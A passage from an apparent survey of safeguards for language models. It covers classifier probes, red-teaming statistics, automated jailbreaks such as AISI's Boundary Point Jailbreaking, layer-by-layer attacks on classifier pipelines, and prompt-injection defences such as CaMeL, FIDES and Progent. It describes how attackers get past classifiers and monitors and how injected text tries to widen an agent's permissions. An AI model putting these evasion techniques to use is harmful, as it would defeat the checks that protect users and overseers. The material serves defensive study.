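Suppose 15 tokens score −4 and one scores 8. The high-scoring token alone would give a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average score is −3.25, which gives about 4%. If all 16 tokens score 2, the average is also 2 and the probability is 88%, so the probe still responds to steady evidence. In use, the system replaces the 16-token window with a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because it then has to store only one number.

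Training the probe raises another difficulty. Each example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to judge an answer before it is complete. Two exchanges might open with the same harmless paragraph about laboratory equipment, after which only one turns to making a weapon. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 50% throughout the shared paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues instead weighted the error at each token by

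exp(*z̄*ₜ) / (sum of exp(*z̄*) over all tokens in the exchange)

This gives most of the weight to the tokens that the probe scores highest. The harmless opening of a harmful exchange scores low, so it counts for little. A high score in a harmless exchange counts heavily, as it should, because in use a single false alarm would stop the answer.

The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges with earlier red-teamers whose attacks they had not used in training. When the probe used every layer of the model, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. It did better than the small classifier from the cascade and nearly as well as the larger one, but wrongly flagged harmless scientific requests more often. This was a static test, so the attackers had not been trying to fool the probe.

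### The system of January 2026

The second generation, which Cunningham and colleagues call Constitutional Classifiers++, combines these parts to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5:

1. The probe scores every exchange as the model writes.
2. If the score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to an exchange classifier trained from Claude Haiku 4.5. This happens to about 5.5% of traffic.
3. The system combines the two scores as 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier).
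4. If the combined score is too high, the system blocks the answer.

With a weighted average, an attacker gains less by fooling only the second classifier. For example, if the probe's score is 3 and the system blocks anything above zero, the attacker has to push the classifier's score below about −3.7. The combination also worked better in tests than a pair of external classifiers, apparently because the probe made different mistakes. The researchers tuned each pair's weights on the same attacks they used to report results, which slightly inflates every pair's performance, but equal weights did nearly as well.

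From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran a shadow deployment, in which the system scored real traffic to Sonnet 4.5. It flagged 0.05% of queries. Some of those may have been real attacks, so the share of harmless queries it flagged could be lower. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system would add about 1% to Claude Opus 4's computing costs.

Anthropic describes the final system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% improvement on the first generation's 0.38%. The two figures measure different things, because 0.38% was an uncertain estimate of the increase in refusals, based on a small sample. Cunningham and colleagues also rebuilt the older design for comparison, and it refused 0.073% of queries in its first week of real use. The exchange classifier and the cascade refused fewer queries than the final system. The reduction in computation is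 much clearer than the reduction in refusals.

| System | Relative cost | Queries refused or flagged | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 | 1.87 (1.00 to 3.20) |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.88 (0.11 to 3.20) |
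| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.88 (0.29 to 2.05) |
| Probe with exchange classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.51 (0.01 to 2.81) |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. The one vulnerability they found took 30 hours.

### What one vulnerability in 198,000 queries can show

The intervals in the table assume that vulnerabilities turn up at random at a steady rate. If a campaign would produce *m* of them on average, the Poisson formula gives the chance of finding exactly *n* as

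e^(−*m*) × *m*ⁿ / *n*!

Each interval contains the rates that fit the observed count reasonably well. The intervals for the oldest and newest systems mostly overlap, because a count of one gives only a rough estimate of the underlying rate.

A direct comparison gives the same impression. If the two systems were equally easy to break, each of the 14 vulnerabilities would have had a 22% chance of turning up in the newer system's campaign, which had 22% of the queries. The chance that at most one would do so is

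0.78¹⁴ + 14 × 0.22 × 0.78¹³ ≈ 0.15

A result this good would occur about 15% of the time even if the new system were no better than the old one. The best estimate is that an attacker needs 3.7 times as many queries to break the new system, but the data are consistent with anything from about half as many to more than 150 times as many.

The evidence for exchange classifiers in general is somewhat better. The three systems that use one had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries combined. If they were no better than the old design, they would have had eight or fewer of the 21 vulnerabilities only about 4% of the time. The data therefore moderately support checking the request and answer together, but they can't show that the final system is more robust than the cascade before it.

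The uncertainty is larger than these calculations suggest. A person usually finds a vulnerability after working for hours and learning from failures, so queries aren't independent draws. For the last two systems, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants practice questions with their rubrics, and raised the top prize to $35,000. The practice material should have helped the attackers. But Anthropic also cut the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions, which may have discouraged people from submitting some that would have counted as high-risk vulnerabilities.

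The report that nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system also needs careful interpretation. Attackers found four jailbreaks for the old system that worked on all eight questions. At that rate, 198,000 queries would produce 1.1 such jailbreaks on average, and none about 32% of the time. The claim also uses a strict definition, under which a universal jailbreak must get sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues describe universal jailbreaks in general as working on most questions in a domain, and the one high-risk vulnerability worked on at least six of the eight.

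### An automated attack by the UK AI Security Institute

In February 2026, AISI announced that it had used an automated attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, to break the classifiers guarding two leading models. The only feedback the attack needs is whether the system blocked each attempt. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on questions about biological misuse that were not used to develop the attack. Before the attack, both systems scored zero on a rubric that graded answers for specific technical details.

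| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Date of test | 27 November 2025 | 6 to 7 November 2025 |
| Queries to develop the attack | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Cost | $330 | $210 |
| Average score | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Average best score per question | 39.9% | 94.3% |
| Average score with follow-up prompting | 68% | not reported |
| Average best score with follow-up prompting | 80.4% | not reported |

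The average scores leave out attempts that produced no answer, so they overstate what a single attempt would yield. The best scores come from up to 50 attempts per question. The two models were also tested on different sets of questions, so the table doesn't show that GPT-5's safeguards were weaker.

The test of Sonnet 4.5 took place four days before the new system's shadow deployment began, so the attack broke the classifiers Anthropic was using in November 2025, not the system in the last row of the earlier table. The result doesn't show whether the new system would have withstood the attack. That system's red-teaming used 198,000 queries, less than a third of the number in this attack, and the experts who broke the cascade had also used automated tools.

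The attack would have been much harder for an ordinary criminal than its $330 cost suggests. The companies had exempted the researchers' accounts from bans, and UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* acknowledges that a standard account would probably be banned after so many blocked requests. The attack took months to develop, and a researcher at one of the companies needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with AISI's help. AISI withheld some details of the method and released no code or attack text.

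AISI told both companies about the attack at least six weeks before publication. Both reproduced it, developed measures against it, and were working with AISI to test further defences. Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have met its bounty programme's standard for a universal jailbreak. It also said it knew of no earlier fully automated attack to succeed without inside access to its classifiers. Davies and colleagues expect that better classifiers alone would struggle to stop such attacks, and recommend adding batch-level monitoring, which can detect the unusual volume of blocked requests.

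### Whether the layers fail independently

Developers often describe classifiers and the model's own training as layers, each stopping some attacks that the others miss. As with injection detectors, adding layers helps less if an attacker can find text that gets past all of them, which is easier when the attacker can work on one layer at a time.

McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, tested this on a pipeline they built from open models, with an input classifier and an output classifier around Qwen3-14B. They set the thresholds so that the pipeline blocked 15% of harmless requests, which is far too many for most products, so the test favoured the defence. They used ClearHarm, a set of requests chosen because any useful answer would be dangerous.

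An existing attack that rewords requests persuasively never succeeded against the complete pipeline. When the researchers developed a separate attack for each layer and combined them, they succeeded on 71% of the requests. They needed to know only which layer had blocked each attempt. Attacks they developed on their own substitute pipeline succeeded against the target 33% of the time.

The layers still gave some protection. Even the best combined attack did worse than the rewording attack did on the model with no classifiers, partly because the text that fooled one layer distracted the model from the question. The study used small open classifiers, and its output classifier judged the finished answer without seeing the request. The carried-over attack would not have worked on a classifier that checks the answer as the model writes it. The 71% is therefore not an estimate for Claude or GPT-5,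 though McKenzie and colleagues report that attacking components separately also revealed weaknesses in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.

AISI's attack similarly used an automated search only to get past the classifiers, and a simple jailbreak found by people to get past the model's own refusals. Against experts, the model's safety training added little to the classifiers' protection.

A probe may be more independent because it uses the model's activations instead of the text, and Anthropic argues that activations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than the model's answer. But McKenzie and colleagues cite research by Bailey and colleagues in which attackers got past such monitors by disguising the activations. The evidence that the probe and the external classifier make different mistakes comes from old attacks, and someone attacking the combined system would look for text that fools both.

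McKenzie and colleagues advise developers to make every refusal look the same and take the same time, so that an attacker can't tell which layer blocked a request. They also recommend training classifiers on private data and not releasing closely related ones, so that attackers find it harder to practise on a substitute. Cunningham and colleagues warn that faults in the surrounding software sometimes worked as jailbreaks during their own testing, however good the classifiers were.

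### Sending flagged requests to a weaker model

A flagged request can go to a less capable model instead of being refused. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a competing model on Claude's answers). When a classifier flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered it, and the user received a notice. A small number of approved organisations could use the same underlying model, under the name Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards removed.

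A false positive does less harm under this arrangement, because the user usually still gets an answer. Anthropic could therefore set the classifiers to flag far more than weapons questions. It reported that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure can't be compared directly with the 0.05% of queries flagged in the earlier shadow deployment, because a session can contain many queries. The arrangement depends on the weaker model being safe enough to answer the flagged requests. An attacker who gets past the classifier gains only the stronger model's additional capabilities.

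Routing also makes a model harder to assess. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8. A published score for a routed system may therefore combine answers from two models. The notice to users is fair to honest customers, but it also reveals to attackers that a classifier stopped the request, which is the kind of information McKenzie and colleagues advise hiding.

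Before Fable 5 launched, outsiders made about 100,000 attempts to jailbreak it in a public bounty programme, over an estimated 1,000 hours. They found two jailbreaks that worked on particular tasks but no universal one, as SC Media reports from the system card. AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short first test. Soon after the launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model, which Anthropic denied, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

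### Where developers set the line

Disputes of this kind partly depend on what the classifiers are supposed to block. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, which Fable 5 should always block.
- High-risk dual uses, such as developing an exploit, which security professionals also need. Fable 5 should block these until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users.
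- Low-risk dual uses, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find. Fable 5 should allow many of these but still blocks a large share.
- Benign uses, such as debugging, which it should allow.

Anthropic deliberately sets the classifier's threshold low enough to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this range of requests the safety margin. A jailbreak may get one of these requests past the classifier without giving access to anything dangerous.

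In June 2026, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic classed the jailbreak as minor. It had a strong commercial interest in that conclusion, but comparing Fable 5 with other models is a sensible test, since a jailbreak adds little danger if it yields only what anyone can get elsewhere.

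Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The 99% figure is a static result because it applies to one known technique. The government lifted the controls at the end of June.

In biology, by contrast, Anthropic loosened its restrictions after launching Fable 5 with almost all questions blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution with advice from experts, spelled out the harmless uses in detail, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model. Users could now ask Fable 5 about symptoms or laboratory results, but questions about virology, toxicology and drug design were still sent to the weaker model. Anthropic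 checked that the classifier still generally caught dangerous content, but its announcement gives no new red-teaming results, so the effect of the narrower rules on determined attackers is unclear.

### The rules in late 2026

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* sets out the current rules for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2.

| Flagged request | What happens |
|---|---|
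| Biology and chemistry | Opus 5 answers |
| Some work on developing large language models | Opus 5 answers |
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | The system blocks the request |

Claude's own apps switch to the weaker model automatically, but developers who use Anthropic's API have to set this up. If they don't, they receive a notice that the model has stopped. The weaker model has its own safeguards and may also block the request.

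The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories. A message about toxicology in someone's inbox could therefore move her conversation to the weaker model, even if she asked only for a summary. An outsider could in principle send such a message to disrupt her work.

Anthropic also charges for some blocked requests to discourage coordinated attacks. It charges for those involving biology, distillation and language-model development, where its false positive rates are lowest, but not for cybersecurity, where it would more often charge customers for harmless requests blocked by mistake. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, 660,000 blocked requests of 1,000 tokens each would cost $6,600. A well-funded group could afford that, but it is 20 times what AISI spent on its attack on Sonnet 4.5.

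Anthropic chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity for Fable 5.1 because the model was more capable, while reducing false positives below their level at Fable 5's launch. It reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, which leaves open whether it found less severe ones.

Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 also block or reroute a small set of requests. Anthropic is refining their safeguards, partly by considering how much it trusts the user's account. This could help with high-risk dual-use requests, where a penetration tester and a criminal may type the same words and only information from outside the conversation can tell them apart.

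## Restricting an agent's actions with rules outside the model

Prompt warnings, detectors and training are all meant to stop a model from obeying instructions in a stranger's email. External enforcement limits the damage when the model obeys anyway. Ordinary code outside the model checks each action or answer against a set of rules before it takes effect. If the rules forbid the email assistant from sending a contract to a stranger, the code blocks the email even when an attacker has persuaded the model to send it.

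*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that even a completely compromised model can't send a secret over a network route that the surrounding system doesn't provide. The developer can check whether a recipient is on a list, for example, instead of having to judge whether a text is hostile, which is harder because it depends on the text's meaning.

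### Permissions, checks and labels

Most of the ideas behind these systems date from the 1970s. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the permissions it needs for its current task. An assistant summarising an inbox, for example, needs permission to read email but not to send it. A reference monitor is the code that checks every action against the rules. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the original 1972 description required the monitor to be impossible to bypass, impossible to tamper with, and small enough for people to verify.

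Information-flow labels record how far to trust a piece of data and who may see it. In the simplest scheme, which *Flowsh* (2026) sets out, an integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label marks it as public or secret. When a program combines data, the result takes the stricter label of each kind, so a summary of nineteen trusted emails and one untrusted email is labelled untrusted.

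A more detailed confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data. If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the permitted readers of two documents, the permitted readers of anything made from both are

*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂

Suppose the user, her solicitor and her client may read the contract, and the user, her client and her manager may read an email about it. Then only the user and her client may read a summary of both.

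These labels support two basic rules. The integrity rule allows a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced it. The confidentiality rule allows the agent to send data only if every recipient is permitted to read it. A developer can require both rules or accept either. If either is enough, the user can send the contract to someone who isn't a permitted reader, as long as no untrusted data influenced the decision.

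### The inbox under CaMeL

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, builds on a design by Willison that divides the work between two models. As Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, explain, a planning model decides what to do but never reads untrusted text directly, and a quarantined model reads untrusted text but can't use tools. When the user asks for a summary of her unread messages, CaMeL works as follows:

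1. The planning model receives only her request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the unread emails, asks the quarantined model to summarise them and shows her the result.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It fetches the twenty emails and tags them with their source and permitted readers.
3. The quarantined model reads the emails and returns a summary. The stranger's line may fool it, but it has no mail program to call.
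4. The interpreter gives the summary tags based on those of the emails, then shows it to the user.

The program contains no step that sends anything, and the stranger's email arrives too late to add one.

This separation isn't enough when the user's request involves sending something. Suppose she asks the assistant to send the signed contract to her client, at the address in the client's latest email. The program has to find that email, have the quarantined model extract the address, and send the contract there. A stranger posing as the client could supply a different address, and the contract would go to the wrong person even though the plan stayed the same.

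CaMeL therefore also checks the data before each tool call. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes a policy as receiving the tool's name, its arguments and the tags on those arguments, then returning "allow" or "deny". A policy for email might require either that the recipient's address came from the user or her contacts, or that the recipient is permitted to read the contract. The stranger's address would fail both tests. An ordinary sandbox, which limits what a program can access, offers less protection. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if a sandbox permits outgoing mail, an attacker can still use an injected prompt to send data in a plausible email.

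In the original evaluation, which Narisetty and colleagues summarise, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. No attack within its threat model succeeded.

### How FIDES and Progent differ

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that keeps the usual agent loop, in which a model chooses each step after seeing the result of the last. FIDES labels individual pieces of data and the conversation as a whole. Once the model reads an untrusted email, FIDES labels the conversation untrusted too and blocks consequential actions such as sending mail to an outside address.

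On its own, this rule would block some legitimate requests. If a user asked the model to forward her client's latest email to her manager, the model couldn't send it after reading it. FIDES avoids this problem by storing untrusted results in variables. The model sees only a variable's name, which it can pass to another tool without reading the contents. If the task depends on something in the contents, the model can query a quarantined model that answers in a fixed format, such as yes or no. An attacker might make that answer false but couldn't use it to supply an email address. An answer chosen from *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits of information, which is one bit for a yes or no.

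With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo. Without policy checks, practical attacks succeeded against every design that Costa and colleagues tested, including FIDES, so hiding text in variables doesn't replace the checks. FIDES with the checks on completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when run on GPT-4o, and 16% more on OpenAI's o1. Its extra machinery reduced utility by 6.3% when the checks were off.

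*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks each tool call against a policy, which is a list of rules about tool names and arguments. It doesn't track where the data came from. For the inbox, a policy might allow the agent to read unread messages and to send email only to the user's manager. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows and returns an error message, so the agent can continue with the rest of the task.

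A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent reads any outside content. It can then propose changes as the agent learns more. To check a change, let A(*P*) be the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows. A solver, which is a program that decides logical formulas, tests whether the new policy *P*′ satisfies

A(*P*′) ⊆ A(*P*)

A policy change that adds no permissions takes effect automatically. Any other change needs approval, either from a person or through a setting chosen in advance. Injected text might fool the model that writes the policy, but it can't give the agent a new permission without that approval.

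With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% and largely preserved utility. In this test, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every expansion of the policy, to imitate a careless user. When they kept the first policy fixed, the attack success rate was 2.5%. They left out two attacks that get an agent to choose a different but legitimate hotel, because Progent isn't designed to stop them.

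| | CaMeL | FIDES | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Writes a program before reading outside content | Chooses one step at a time | Chooses one step at a time |
| What the code checks | Source and permitted readers of each argument | Labels on the conversation and data | Tool names and arguments |
| Source of the rules | The developer | The developer | A model, plus any fixed rules people add |
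| Use with an existing agent | Requires a rebuild | Requires a new planner | Fits between the agent and its tools |

Progent is the easiest of the three to add to an existing product, but it can't distinguish an address the user typed from one a stranger supplied. A policy that lets the agent send the contract to any address also allows the stranger's. The policy could allow only the client's address, but then someone has to know that address in advance.

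### Tests with attackers who adapt

To beat one of these systems, an attacker must either reach the goal through actions the rules allow or change the rules. Attackers may be able to change Progent's rules because the model that proposes policy updates reads tool results. Shi and colleagues tested this by planting text that urged the model to permit more tools, and by running an automated attacker called AgentVigil. They again approved every expansion. Attack success rose only slightly, and Narisetty and colleagues put the range at roughly 0.5 to 4.2%.

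In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues also ran their own test of Progent, using a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, as both the agent and the policy writer. The standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without a defence and 4.2% with Progent. The adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time with Progent. Utility under attack fell from 45.2% without a defence to 27.1% with Progent under the standard attack and 25.8% under the adaptive one. Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

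This is weak evidence that Progent can withstand a capable attacker. The researchers wrote one attack template by hand, which presented the harmful action as a routine, pre-approved step. They suspect that this softer wording made the agent less likely to obey. In one of the three groups of tasks, no attack worked even without a defence, so the comparison depends on the other two. The researchers also work for LaunchSafe, which sells agent security tools and has an interest in this kind of defence.

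In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a stronger and much broader test on AgentDojo, with ten defences and five models. In each round, an attacking model used the number of earlier successes to generate a possible explanation for the results and write a new injection. It had six rounds for each goal and received no other feedback. The table gives percentages for GPT-4o mini and includes two further systems, DRIFT and ROPE. DRIFT plans the agent's actions and uses a model to check departures from the plan, while ROPE checks whether sensitive arguments came from the user.

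| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Utility without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6 | 52.4 | 66.7 |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0.0 | 28.0 | 43.9 |
| DataFilter (removes instructions) | 12.6 | 33.4 | 64.9 |
| DRIFT | 2.6 | 6.4 | 49.1 |
| Progent | 8.2 | 7.7 | 63.2 |
| ROPE | 6.4 | 4.4 | 59.6 |
| CaMeL | 0.0 | 0.0 | 26.3 |

Across all five models, adaptive attacks succeeded between 0 and 1.8% of the time against CaMeL and between 0.5 and 7.7% against Progent. CaMeL's failures all came from the travel tasks. Some may have been the hotel attacks that Shi and colleagues excluded, since these can succeed by getting the agent to make a false recommendation, without a forbidden tool call.

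A determined attacker could probably do better than the attacking model did in these tests. The model didn't know which defence it faced, and it practised against versions of Progent and DRIFT that used a different policy model from the one in the final test. Ma and colleagues also required every reported attack to be new, whereas a real attacker could reuse an old one that worked better. Several of these researchers developed ROPE, so its result needs independent confirmation.

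Other evidence suggests that a policy is safer if a model doesn't choose it during the attack. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) describes agents whose policies limit the text they can generate. When a language model selected the policy, adaptive attacks succeeded in about 10% of banking scenarios and in none of the other three groups of scenarios. If a sound policy is already fixed, an attacker can only steer the agent among the actions the policy allows.

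External enforcement therefore held up much better in tests with adaptive attacks than detectors and prompt wording did. But none of the tests of external enforcement included a large contest with human attackers. In Nasr and colleagues' study of other defences, human attackers succeeded in every scenario they faced.

### Tasks that change along the way

In Ma and colleagues' tests, CaMeL's utility was between 25 and 51 percentage points lower than the undefended agent's, depending on the model, whereas the original evaluation found a loss of seven points. The choice of model probably explains part of the difference, because the planner has to write a working program before it sees any data, and o3 was better suited to this than some of the smaller models. CaMeL's policy checks also affect its utility, which halved on AgentDojo's banking tasks when Garby and colleagues turned the checks on.

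AgentDojo also favours systems that plan in advance. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) count only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks that require the agent to change its plan after seeing new information. They built a benchmark of 60 tasks that all require this. For example, a shop's checkout page might ask the agent to log in first. The agent has to follow such instructions to finish the job, even though they come from an outside source.

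The table shows the percentage of these tasks that agents completed without an attack.

| Model | No defence | CaMeL | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53 | 0 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52 | 0 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60 | 0 | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 0 | 3 |

CaMeL also had an attack success rate of zero, but it completed no tasks, so the rate is weak evidence of security. Its planning model writes a fixed program, which can't include steps that become known only later. Progent can revise its policy, but it had trouble setting permissions when there were many tools, and its mistakes built up over long tasks until it blocked almost every useful tool.

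Li, Wen and colleagues told the agents never to ask the user for confirmation, which kept the tests running but may have made the defences look less useful than they would be with a person available. They also used a fixed attack, which they acknowledge is weak against the newest models, so AgentDyn is better evidence about utility than about security.

The loss of utility may be avoidable. When Ma and colleagues tested ROPE on AgentDyn with GPT-4o mini, the agent completed 43% of tasks, compared with 47% without a defence, and adaptive attacks succeeded 2.9% of the time. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, task completion fell more, from 37% to 25%.

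### Filtering answers for a known secret

Code can also check what a model writes. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* tested this on a chatbot with three secrets in its system prompt, including an access token. An automated attacker tried to extract them, refining its prompts over up to 500 rounds of ten attacks each. The most effective defence was a simple filter in the application code that blocked any answer containing text from the system prompt.

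The output filter prevented every leak in 15,000 attacks by the paper's count, although its six runs of 5,000 would make 30,000. Every defence that relied on a model failed when tested alone. A filter on incoming prompts failed by round 39, written warnings by round 49, and delimiters around the user's text by round 84. Combining these defences worked better than using any one alone. Without the output filter, the combination leaked something in 23 of 5,000 attacks, but the low severity scores mean that none of those answers contained a complete secret.

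A known secret is unusually easy to filter because the developer has the exact string. Code can search each answer for it, and no argument in the attacker's prompt can change the result. A filter for dangerous chemistry, by contrast, has to recognise many possible wordings, including ones its developer has never seen.

The perfect score is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers' test for leaks searched for exact text too. If the model had encoded a secret or spelled it out with spaces, the filter could have missed it and the test would have recorded no leak. The researchers acknowledge this weakness. Most of them work for Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems.

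A safer design keeps the secret out of the prompt. The application can store the access token in separate code and let the model request an action that uses it, so the model has no token to reveal. The contract is harder to protect this way because the assistant may need to read it, and a summary can reveal the price without repeating any sentence from the contract. CaMeL and FIDES can still restrict who receives such a summary, because they label it according to the documents it came from.

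### Misleading text and instructions the user needs

Rules about actions don't stop an email from corrupting the summary. The stranger could get the assistant to report that the client's bank details have changed, and the user might then pay the wrong account herself. The confidentiality rule doesn't help either, because the user is allowed to read the summary. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's developers explicitly exclude such attacks, and Shi and colleagues exclude them for Progent.

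Some tasks also require the assistant to act on untrusted content, like the bill payments that MELON stopped. If the rules reject an account number that appears only in the bill, the assistant can't pay it. If they accept the number, anyone who can alter the bill can redirect the payment.

Ma and colleagues measured how much this matters by sorting AgentDojo's tasks according to what the user left open. On GPT-4o mini with no defence, the fixed attack succeeded in 43% of cases when the request gave every detail, 64% when the agent had to look up some details, and 88% when outside content determined what the agent should do. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept the success rate at or below 11% in every group on the three main models. However, Progent and DRIFT often achieved this by allowing only tools that read data, which can prevent the agent from finishing the task. On another model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash,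 adaptive attacks still got past Progent in five of the 24 cases where outside content determined what the agent should do.

Agents that operate a computer by clicking on the screen are even harder to restrict, because a rule may have to allow or block a click without any information about what the click will do. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to such agents. Fake cookie notices still misled them, and attacks that altered on-screen pixels got past even the strictest set of additional checks.

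### Wrong labels and side channels

These systems rely on data being labelled correctly at the start, so pasted text and stolen email accounts can defeat them too. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the deployed version of FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. Treating unlabelled data as untrusted would be safer, but it would break more tasks until developers added the missing labels.

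The checks also have to cover every way the agent can act. Progent can run as a proxy between an agent and its outside tools, but the proxy doesn't check calls to tools built into the agent. A developer who installs it this way has to remove those tools or restrict them separately.

Even when data is labelled correctly, a program can leak secrets through side channels, where its behaviour reveals them. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two side channels in their own system, and Garby and colleagues describe two leaks in its label tracking. One of these leaks can occur when a program makes a choice that depends on a secret. Suppose a program starts with a public note reading "high value" and changes it only if a contract is worth less than a million dollars. CaMeL marks the note as secret if the program changes it. Otherwise, the note keeps its public label, and the program can send it to someone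 who shouldn't know the contract's value.

The other leak comes from ordinary Python code, outside the part of CaMeL that tracks labels, that reruns a program after a failure. Whether a rule blocks a run can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret. If the code keeps retrying, an attacker could learn the whole secret one bit at a time.

Garby and colleagues built a programming language for agents to close such gaps. They gave computer-checked proofs that secret inputs can't affect public results and untrusted inputs can't affect trusted ones. The guarantee doesn't cover exceptions the programmer explicitly declares or what someone can learn from whether the program finishes. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in this language resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL running without its policy checks. The proofs cover how labels spread, so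 a developer can still write a rule that allows too much.

Several allowed actions can also combine to have the same effect as a forbidden one. Damianakis and Psounis list such combinations among CaMeL's remaining weaknesses. For example, one rule might let the assistant save documents to a project folder, and another might let it invite guests to that folder. An attacker who gets the assistant to do both could obtain the contract without the assistant emailing it.

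### Users who approve too readily

When the rules can't settle a case, many systems ask the user. This works if she notices that the address is wrong, but Costa and colleagues warn that frequent requests tire users and give attackers a chance to deceive them. A request such as "Send contract to client?" also gives her too little information to catch the theft. The request should show the full address and where the assistant found it.

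Progent requires a person's approval for policy updates that add permissions, which made up only 6% of updates in Shi and colleagues' AgentDojo tests. No attack succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion. However, the researchers assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would never allow payments to unrestricted recipients and would reject any malicious address. The result shows what careful review could achieve, but it doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would approve an unsafe update.

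## Watching and repairing a deployed system

A recipient rule or an answer filter checks one action or one exchange at a time. After release, a defender can also look for patterns across many requests, close accounts, pay outsiders to report weaknesses, retrain the model on new attacks and limit retries. Each measure hinders some attackers but misses others.

| Measure | Raises costs for | Misses |
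|---|---|---|
| Batch-level monitoring | Someone who sends many related requests, even from several accounts | Someone whose requests resemble other customers' and come from accounts with no visible link |
| Account bans | Someone who needs many blocked attempts | Someone with a supply of new accounts, or an outsider who attacks through the victim's account |
| Bug bounties | Someone relying on a weakness that others can also find | Someone who gains more by using a weakness than by reporting it |
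| Retraining on discovered attacks | Someone who reuses a known attack | Someone who invents a new one |
| Limits on retries | Someone who learns from each refusal | Someone who practises elsewhere or switches accounts |

### Harm assembled from harmless-looking requests

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which attackers used its programming agent, Claude Code, against thirty targets. According to *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), the attackers split the work into small tasks that looked like defensive security, such as mapping a system or validating credentials, either of which a system administrator might request. Anthropic identified the operation by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

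Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measured how much an attacker can learn this way. They took multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge of biology and chemistry, kept those that a safety filter flagged, and put the same filter in front of and behind a large model. A smaller attacking model broke each question into innocent-looking ones, collected the answers and used them to choose an option. If it gave the correct option probability *p* before the attack and *q* afterwards, the leak was

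*q* × log(*q* / *p*)

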